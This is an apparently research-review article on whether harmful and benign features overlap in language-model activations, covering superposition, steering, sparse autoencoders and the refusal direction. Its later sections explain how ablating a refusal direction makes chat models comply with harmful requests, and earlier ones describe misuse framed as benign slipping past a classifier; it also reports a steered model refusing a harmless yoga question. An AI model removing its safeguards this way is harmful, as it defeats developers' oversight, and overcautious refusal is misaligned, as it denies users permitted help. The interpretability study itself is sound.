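# Do harmful and benign features share the same activation directions in language models?

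## What does it mean for a harmful and a benign feature to share a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that has learned virology can help a scientist design a vaccine, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A developer may want to remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one. Whether an edit can do that depends on how the network represents what it has learned. Many of its internal representations behave like directions in a space of numbers. If the harmful and useful abilities lie along the same directions, an edit that removes one will damage the other.

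Developers already face a version of this choice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two grant applications that researchers tried to write with its model, Claude. One proposed experiments on how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. A classifier (a separate program that screens requests) blocked it, though Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines. The other concerned the genes that help orthopoxviruses, a group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. The classifier let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Claude drafted it in about an hour, but knowledge of those genes is just as useful for strengthening a virus. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says more generally that reasoning over biological data or guiding laboratory work can serve drug discovery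 and can also help people recreate biological threats.

Both companies were writing about information and how people use it. Although the same facts serve two purposes, a network might still represent "how to weaken a virus" and "how to strengthen a virus" separately.

### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The list usually has several hundred to several thousand entries, and researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

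Activations travel through the model along the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out the steps. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately:

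x ← x + Attn(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

Components only add to the residual stream, so layer 30 can still use a vector that layer 10 wrote. For the same reason, an edit at one layer can affect much later layers.

A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the model represents, such as "this is computer code". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. Each feature has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". We read a feature off an activation by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's unit vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The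 resulting number, called the reading, grows as the activation points further along that direction.

Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis, but they differ on how many features it covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all of them are. The weak form is enough for editing a model along a direction, provided the feature being edited is one of those it covers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features need several dimensions at once. An edit along one direction would change only part of such a feature.

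The usual measure of overlap between two directions is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. At most d directions can all be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so a model that stores more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and how far real language models rely on it is disputed. When one feature is active, others look slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any moment and most pairs are rarely active together.

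A neuron or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such a neuron, but so would other causes. The paper gives an example in which four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training that minimises this loss will produce a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. A neuron that fires for both vaccines and weapons is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores either.

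### What an edit to one feature does to its neighbour

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. In the commonest form, the researcher picks a unit vector v and adds a multiple of it:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes the direction instead:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

The bracketed term is the reading along v, so the formula subtracts all of the activation's v component and leaves a reading of zero. Zero may be an unusual value for the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the edited vector is not guaranteed to have a meaningful position in activation space, and reports a model whose output became nonsense after the edit.

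A two-dimensional example shows how ablating or steering along a harmful direction affects an overlapping benign feature. Let the benign feature be (1, 0), the harmful one (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 0). Both features have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. The activation's projection onto the harmful direction is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so ablation subtracts 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The benign projection drops from 2 to 1.28, a loss of 36%, which is the square of the cosine. Steering by adding 5 units of the harmful direction to the original activation gives (5, 4), which raises the benign projection from 2 to 5.

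If the cosine is 0.1, the harmful feature is roughly (0.1, 0.995). Ablating it lowers the benign reading from 2 to 1.98, a loss of 1%. Adding the same 5 units of it still raises the benign reading by 0.5, a quarter of its original value.

The difference comes from how the size of each edit is set. Ablation subtracts the reading along v, which is already small when the overlap is small, and only a fraction of that amount falls on the benign feature, so the side effect scales with the square of the cosine. In steering, the researcher fixes the amount beforehand, so the side effect is proportional to the cosine and to the amount added. Small overlaps therefore matter much more for addition than for ablation, and a developer who finds that removing a direction has little side effect should not assume the same of adding it.

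When both features are active, the raw drop in the benign reading can overstate how much ablation damages the benign feature. Two units of each feature give (3.2, 1.6) and a benign reading of 3.2. Ablating the harmful direction again leaves (1.28, −0.96), so the reading falls by 60%. But 1.2 of the original 3.2 was interference from the harmful feature. The benign feature's own contribution fell from 2 to 1.28, the same 36% drop as before.

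In real models, adding one feature's direction to an activation also shifts other features whose directions overlap with it. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard in two Llama models from Meta, one small and one large. They moved a word's representation along one direction by a third of the activation's length, then asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Those ratings also shifted, and the size and sign of each shift followed the cosine between the two directions. Both the intended and unintended shifts were much weaker in the large model, which Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute more to a general resistance to steering than to greater independence of the features.

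We have not yet explained where the cosine comes from. At least four different situations can lead a researcher to report that a harmful and a benign feature share a direction, and they require different remedies.

### Crowding

If a model has more features than dimensions, the directions for "designs vaccines" and "enhances pathogens" may overlap only because some pairs have to. In that case, the activation (2, 0) in the worked example contains two units of the benign feature and none of the harmful one. Its reading of 1.2 along the harmful direction is entirely interference, and ablation subtracted those 1.2 units even though the harmful feature was absent. A developer who could work out which features were present, and how strongly, would have subtracted nothing and left the benign feature intact.

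Researchers try to do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues approximate an activation x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a unit vector, fᵢ(x) is its strength on that input and b is a constant offset. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder holds the directions. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength, and the second penalty keeps most strengths at zero. From a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries, known as latents. A latent may not match one of the model's own features, because a larger dictionary can split it into narrower latents and a more specific latent can activate in its place on some inputs.

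If a model placed its features at random, crowding would produce a typical cosine of about 1/√d between two features in d dimensions, which is about 0.051 in 384 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the derivation. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so each of the d entries in a random unit vector contributes 1/d on average and has a typical size of about 1/√d. The cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one such entry. Ablating a direction that overlaps with a benign feature only by chance would reduce that feature's reading by about 1/d, or one part in 4,096 in a 4,096-dimensional model. Random crowding is therefore a poor explanation for a single ablation that does visible damage.

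Training does not necessarily place features at random, though. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some pairs of features ended up as exact opposites. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found that trained representations fit in many more nearly perpendicular directions than a standard estimate from random projections allows. A model could keep important pairs of features further apart than random placement would, or place two features close together because they almost never occur together.

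The 1/√d yardstick also assumes that vectors scatter evenly around zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) makes explicit that this scale appears once any dominant average has been removed. Token embeddings often fail this condition. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines between them in almost all the models it covers. Guha studied dozens of open models and found that the cosines cluster tightly around zero in one group, while the average cosine in the other is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. If every vector contains the same large offset, they all point in similar directions, whatever they represent. A fairer baseline for a given model is the cosine between unrelated directions from that model, after subtracting the average. Embeddings are still only a stand-in for the features in the middle layers,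 and Guha presents the step from embeddings to those features as a hypothesis.

Even with those cautions, some measured overlaps are far too large to be chance. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared directions for different moral foundations (broad kinds of moral concern, such as care or fairness) in two sizes of OLMo-2, an open model. The average cosine was 0.26 in the smaller model and 0.24 in the larger, around ten times what random directions would give in a space of a few thousand dimensions. With that much overlap, ablating one direction removes about 6% of the other feature's signal, while steering along one direction moves the activation about a quarter as far along the other.

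Kozlowski and Boutyline's results suggest that such overlaps arise because the concepts have something in common. The cosines between their 32 directions matched the correlations between the corresponding scales in a survey of 1,750 people, and a shortage of space in the model would not by itself reproduce people's associations. If the directions were at right angles, each would explain about 3% of the variance among them. Instead, three components together explained more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, and the leading component ran roughly from bad to good.

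### One feature with two uses

In the extreme case, the harmful and benign features are the same feature. A model may use a single representation of virology knowledge whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. The cosine between the two features is then 1, and ablating one completely removes the other. Adding dimensions or learning a better dictionary would not separate the harmful use from the benign one.

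A partial version is probably more common, and the numbers in the worked example apply to it unchanged. Let (1, 0) stand for knowledge of virology and (0, 1) for the aim of making a virus worse. The harmful direction (0.6, 0.8) then combines the two. Ablating it removes 36% of the virology, as before. Ablating only the component (0, 1) removes none, because that component is at right angles to the knowledge. The remedy here is to find and remove only what is specific to the harmful use. The cosine is 0.6 both here and under crowding, so a researcher cannot tell from the angle alone which remedy applies.

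The remedy works only if the model has a feature specific to the harmful use. A request that states a malicious aim probably activates features that a vaccine request does not, but a careful malicious user can ask only for the science. Anthropic found this problem in two further cases, in which researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms and described the work mostly as therapeutic. The company concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm when it cannot establish the user's intent, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer such abilities. That argument is about filtering requests and answers, but it also applies to edits inside the model, because the activations do not distinguish two uses that differ only in what a person does afterwards.

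### A mixed estimate

Researchers estimate a model's features rather than observing them directly. The most common estimate is the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the direction will also reflect any differences between them other than harmfulness. For example, if the harmful prompts are mostly about pathogens and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the direction will include some biology unrelated to harm.

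Suppose a model represents a harmful feature and a benign one in orthogonal directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the harmful prompts contain on average 3 more units of the harmful feature and 1 more of the benign feature than the harmless prompts. The estimated difference is then (3, 1). Its cosine with the benign feature is 1/√10, about 0.32, so ablating it removes 10% of the benign feature. Ablation also leaves some of the harmful feature behind. An activation of (2, 0) becomes (0.2, −0.6), which keeps a tenth of its harmful reading and gains a negative benign reading. A researcher who saw only the effect on the benign feature might report that the model entangles the two features, when the overlap actually came from the choice of prompts.

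When the overlap comes from a poor estimate of a direction, a better estimate can reduce it, as an experiment on refusal shows. A refusal direction is one whose removal makes a chat model stop refusing and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the difference-in-means direction with one that they found by optimisation, penalising changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the scores of seven chat models by 3.0 to 8.3 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Removing the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The drop was 40% smaller on average, though only 10% smaller in one model. So a good part of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthful answering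 came from the estimate. The remaining drop may reflect a real overlap inside the models, or an estimate that is still imperfect.

### Separate directions that later layers combine

Even when two features are exactly orthogonal and both directions are estimated correctly, removing one can affect how later layers use the other. Suppose a benign feature has direction (1, 0), a harmful one has direction (0, 1), and a unit in a later layer adds the two readings and outputs only the excess over 3. For an activation of (2, 2), the total is 4 and the unit outputs 1. Ablating the harmful direction leaves (2, 0). The benign reading is still 2, but the total is now below 3, so the unit outputs 0 and any useful behaviour that depended on its output is lost.

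What counts, then, is how later layers read a feature as well as how earlier ones store it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature two vectors, a representation vector a that stores it and a probe vector b that reads it. If feature j is present with strength zⱼ, the probe for feature i returns

Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)

Feature j disturbs the measurement of feature i only to the extent that bᵢ·aⱼ differs from zero. The angle between the two stored vectors does not appear in the formula. In the earlier example, the benign vector (1, 0) and the harmful vector (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. If a later layer reads the benign feature with the probe (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to the harmful vector, it gets 2 from the original activation (2, 0). The reading is still 2 after ablating the harmful direction or adding 5 harmful units.

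Garg and colleagues show that when a model has more features than dimensions, some probes must pick up other features, though the interference can stay small as long as few features are active together. The spillovers that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured suggest that, at least for everyday concepts, the parts of real models that read features do not cancel out the overlap in how those features are stored. A developer therefore cannot rely on probes to separate overlapping features, and has to check what an edit does downstream.

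*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case that theories of steering often start from, in which concepts that do not logically interfere have perpendicular directions and steering one does not change the others. These directions are perpendicular under a "causal" inner product, which may differ from the ordinary inner product used in cosine similarity.

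Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether two refusal directions at right angles act independently. They searched for a second refusal direction at 90 degrees to the difference-in-means one, ablated each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the residual stream at each layer on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass only if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they found a refusal direction that comes close to passing this test against the difference-in-means direction, but finding such a direction requires running the model with the ablations applied.

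## Do language models really store features in superposition?

Crowding can explain an overlap between a harmful and a benign feature only if models hold more features than they have dimensions. For several years, most interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, believed they do. Their evidence came mainly from experiments with toy networks in 2022 and a study of a very small language model in 2023. In late 2026, several researchers challenged this view, including one who had helped introduce it.

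### Why packing pays

Elhage and colleagues wanted a network whose features they knew in advance, so they made the features up. Each input was a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number was zero with probability S and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error, weighting some features more than others.

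When the network had two dimensions and five features that were always active, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

The smallest case, two features sharing one dimension, shows why. The network can drop the second feature, or it can give the two opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. Errors arise only when both features are active and partly cancel. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error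 is p²/3. Dropping the second feature and always outputting zero for it gives an error of p/3. At p = 0.05, using opposite directions therefore gives a twentieth of the error from dropping the feature. At p = 1 the two errors are equal, and dropping is better once the network uses b to output the missing feature's average.

Real features do not occur independently. For example, a text that mentions a virus's genes is more likely than most to mention its symptoms. In the toy networks, features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there were enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions they ended up close together, and with fewer still the network kept a single direction for their average. Placing such features close together causes little error, because when A makes B look slightly active, B usually is active. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

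Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on three pairs of features, where the two features in a pair were always active together. When the features were sparse, their six directions formed a regular hexagon with partners side by side. Partners were therefore 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so ablating one feature would remove a quarter of its partner. As the features became active more often, the partners merged. If real models behave like this, the pairs that a developer most wants to separate will overlap the most, because knowledge of how a virus spreads and knowledge of how to make it spread faster occur in the same texts. However, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the toy network's behaviour applies to real networks.

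A year later, Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer. They closely studied one dictionary with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. The typical latent made sense to a human reader, unlike the typical neuron. This suggests that the layer held several times more features than neurons, but doesn't prove it, because an autoencoder built to return thousands of sparse directions will do so whether or not the model computes with them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

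Their experiments also confirmed that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

### The case that neurons are clean

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found the example that introduced the idea, an image network in which a car feature appeared to be spread across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

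Almost no neuron in the last layer of the same network, InceptionV1, was interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for specific cars.

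His main evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in the 2023 model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability scale.

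Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function. The second choice matters for most of the remaining mixtures, which he argues arise because neurons pick up related inputs one after another during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had followed its training would see one function that had broadened, though the finished neuron might look polysemantic. The history explains why these inputs share a neuron, but switching the neuron off would still affect how the model handles all of them.

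In a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were polysemantic.

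They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because for a neuron that responds to vaccines, the description "biology" would work as well as "vaccines". In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, and this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture a good deal of what neurons do when they fire strongly, which is when they have most of their effect.

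Most earlier work studied which inputs make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes when it fires. Each time, it adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. If the neuron were a fragment of many unrelated features, that vector should promote several unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Judged only by its inputs, this neuron would look polysemantic.

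That neuron has one clear function, but a developer who switched it off to suppress knowledge of the password cracker would also weaken the model's answers about the Gospels. This matters for safety work because it shows that even a neuron with one function can have both harmful and benign uses. The overlap here comes from one feature having two uses rather than from several features being crowded together.

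In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons are worse than SAE latents for explaining subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They looked for a small set of units that could produce the behaviour when every other unit was fixed at its average value, and whose removal would destroy it. A set of about 200 MLP neurons passed both tests almost perfectly and was as small as the sets built from SAE latents.

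Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they used the entries of an MLP's output vector in place of its neurons. An MLP first computes its neurons' activations, passing each one separately through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them into the output vector. When Arora and colleagues used the output entries instead of the neurons, they needed about 100 times as many units. The nonlinear function gives individual neurons a special status that the output entries lack, so researchers say the neurons form a privileged basis.

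### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though in one of them it grew only 1.4-fold.

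Another reason to doubt the results from mixture-of-experts models is that their neurons look selective partly because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, has already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where an expert's tokens have less in common. In that model, counting a shared expert that runs on every token raises the proportion of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%.

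These figures limit how simple a neuron-by-neuron explanation can be, but they are weak evidence for or against superposition. A larger model may represent more properties of each token, and each of 286,000 neurons could still have a single function. An independent attempt to label the neurons would test Cammarata's 90% directly. inneratom-ai plans one but had not published it by late November.

### Neurons and the residual stream

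Most of this dispute is about MLP neurons, whereas most safety work uses directions in the residual stream, including the refusal direction and most steering vectors. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that features can outnumber dimensions whether or not single neurons are interpretable. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues could rotate all the activations in toy networks without such a basis, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Such a space has no natural units for an audit like Cammarata's to inspect.

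In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she believes that typical models compress features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition at every stage would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. She further cites results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. She limits her claim to networks at or close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

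The sizes of real models support her second reason. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Many neurons presumably write similar things, but if even one in a hundred writes something distinct, there are more distinct vectors than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles. If Cammarata is right that neurons have separate, specific functions, his result therefore makes superposition in the residual stream more likely.

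*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why some features will appear connected even though the connection does nothing useful. One feature can influence a later one only by writing to the residual stream, and the later one has to read from the same few dimensions, so even a perfect list of features would not remove these connections. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

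The evidence on whether MLPs can compute in superposition is mixed. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that computed absolute values for more features than they had neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines another toy network, which seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and traces its advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

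Linsefors also has to explain how models can know more facts than they have neurons. Part of the answer may be that a fact doesn't need its own neuron or direction. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed MLPs that store facts without any training. The number of parameters needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best rate that information theory allows. Each neuron in a large model has thousands of parameters, so a model limited only by its parameter count could store far more facts than it has neurons. The construction doesn't show how trained MLPs store facts, but Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest that trained models also spread them out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Deleting one dangerous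 fact may therefore mean changing many neurons that are also needed for related harmless facts.

### Hewitt's counterexamples

Both sides have so far assumed that a direction in the residual stream represents something. Hewitt (2026) challenges that assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using two experiments on common language models. He targets two claims from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that a feature's intensity corresponds to how far the activation extends along its direction. The second is that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors.

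In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the model's activations steered it towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding each of the other three multiples steered it towards a different task instead. If scaling v changed only the intensity of a behaviour, larger multiples would have produced more of the same behaviour.

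In the other experiment, he found two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered the model well towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined the features they stand for, the model should have done something like both of the original tasks.

The nonlinear functions inside a network make such results possible. Let a be the distance an activation has moved along v, and suppose later layers compute

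ReLU(a − 1) − 2 ReLU(a − 2) + ReLU(a − 3)

This is zero up to a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is zero again from a = 3 onwards. A behaviour that depended on it would appear at medium strength and disappear at high strength. Other units could respond to other ranges along the same line. This mechanism shows why a single direction can have several effects, though Hewitt's results do not depend on it.

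One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because an optimiser with thousands of numbers to adjust may find vectors that the model never produces when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to consider difference-in-means vectors or SAE directions more natural. An average over many activations is also an odd object, and vectors found by gradient descent steer the model better while preserving the quality of its output. He accepts that there may be a definition of naturalness that excludes his examples, and invites anyone who cares about naturalness to provide one.

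His reply is stronger on steering than on representation. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to his doubts about the usual methods. Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods at five layers of a small Gemma model, and tested whether each vector broke down into the SAE latents for its concept. The matching latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The steering vectors, the latents, or both are therefore poor estimates of what the model represents, so neither can serve as the standard for which features are natural.

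Still, one plausible definition is that a direction is natural if activations on ordinary text vary along it, over the same range of strengths, and later layers use that variation. Hewitt's experiments do not establish that his vectors meet this definition. He optimised them for their effects on the output, and a vector can affect a model without being one that the model normally uses. His results therefore leave open the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, as he says. But this objection does little to reassure a developer who wants to steer a model, because steering deliberately adds something that the model did not compute, and the edited activation may not stay within the range where the model behaves linearly.

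### What the rival accounts predict

If crowding in the residual stream causes most overlaps, the toy model results suggest that the largest overlaps should be between features that occur in the same texts, such as those for how a toxin acts on the body and how to produce it. Wider models should separate these features better, since the toy models placed such features at right angles when they had enough dimensions.

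Cammarata's account leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. If neurons grow by spreading into neighbouring topics, a neuron that responds to a harmful topic will usually also respond to benign topics close to it in meaning. Switching it off should damage the model's toxicology sooner than its poetry. Larger models should again separate harmful topics from benign ones better, because they can give a specific harmful topic its own neurons, as the larger image networks did with types of car.

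On Linsefors's view, changing a few MLP neurons should have fewer side effects than ablating a residual-stream direction for the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues give a harmless example of a precise neuron edit. They traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found one group of neurons for Texas and another for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. A comparable edit for hazardous knowledge would remove what the model knows about a pathogen and leave its other knowledge of biology, provided the model stores the two in separate neurons.

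Hewitt's experiments imply that a developer cannot work out the side effects of steering from the angles between directions alone, and that steering that is safe at one strength may not be safe at another. A developer who has tested an honesty vector and a refusal vector separately also cannot assume that a model steered with both will be honest and refuse. The experiments do not predict which features will overlap.

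## What does the refusal direction encode?

Much of the research on harmful directions in the residual stream concerns the refusal direction. Researchers identify it by the effects of removing or adding it, which does not show what it encodes. It might encode that the request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or a mixture of several features, some of them benign. If it encodes a mixture, editing the direction affects every feature in it.

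### How researchers find and test the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from safety-testing datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the model's reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

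For each layer and each template token, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations, r, between the harmful and harmless prompts. They tested these candidate vectors on separate prompts and, for each model, kept the one that worked best both for removing refusal when ablated and for causing it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. The averaging doesn't use whether the model refused. The chosen vector still reflects refusal because chat models refuse nearly all such harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, and because the researchers chose it for its effect on refusal.

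They then tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal. They ablated it throughout each model and gave the models 100 new harmful instructions. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models mostly complied. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate model that judged whether the content was unsafe, since a reply with no apology may still be harmless or incoherent.

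To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, they added r at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The edit may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model start a refusal that it then had to justify.

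### What else separates the prompts

A difference in means captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Here the sets differ in topic, tone and how strongly the model represents them as harmful, as well as in whether the model refuses. Averaging over more prompts reduces random noise but does not remove these differences.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) provides direct evidence that tone matters. In eight models, inserting harm-worded text at the end of a prompt raised the refusal rate. The text also shifted the models' activations, and subtracting the average shift cancelled 41% to 92% of the rise, depending on the model. Adding the shift to activations on the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, whereas random directions of the same size raised it by at most 2 points. If a set of harmful prompts contains more alarming words than the harmless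 set, part of the difference between their mean activations will reflect the wording.

### Judging harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful prompts that a model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds, along with refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers after the instruction. At each token, they checked whether activations for the first two kinds of prompt were closer to the cluster of refused harmful prompts or the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

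At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts lay near other harmful prompts whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the template, prompts clustered by the model's response, so harmful prompts that it accepted lay near the accepted harmless ones. The researchers defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction.

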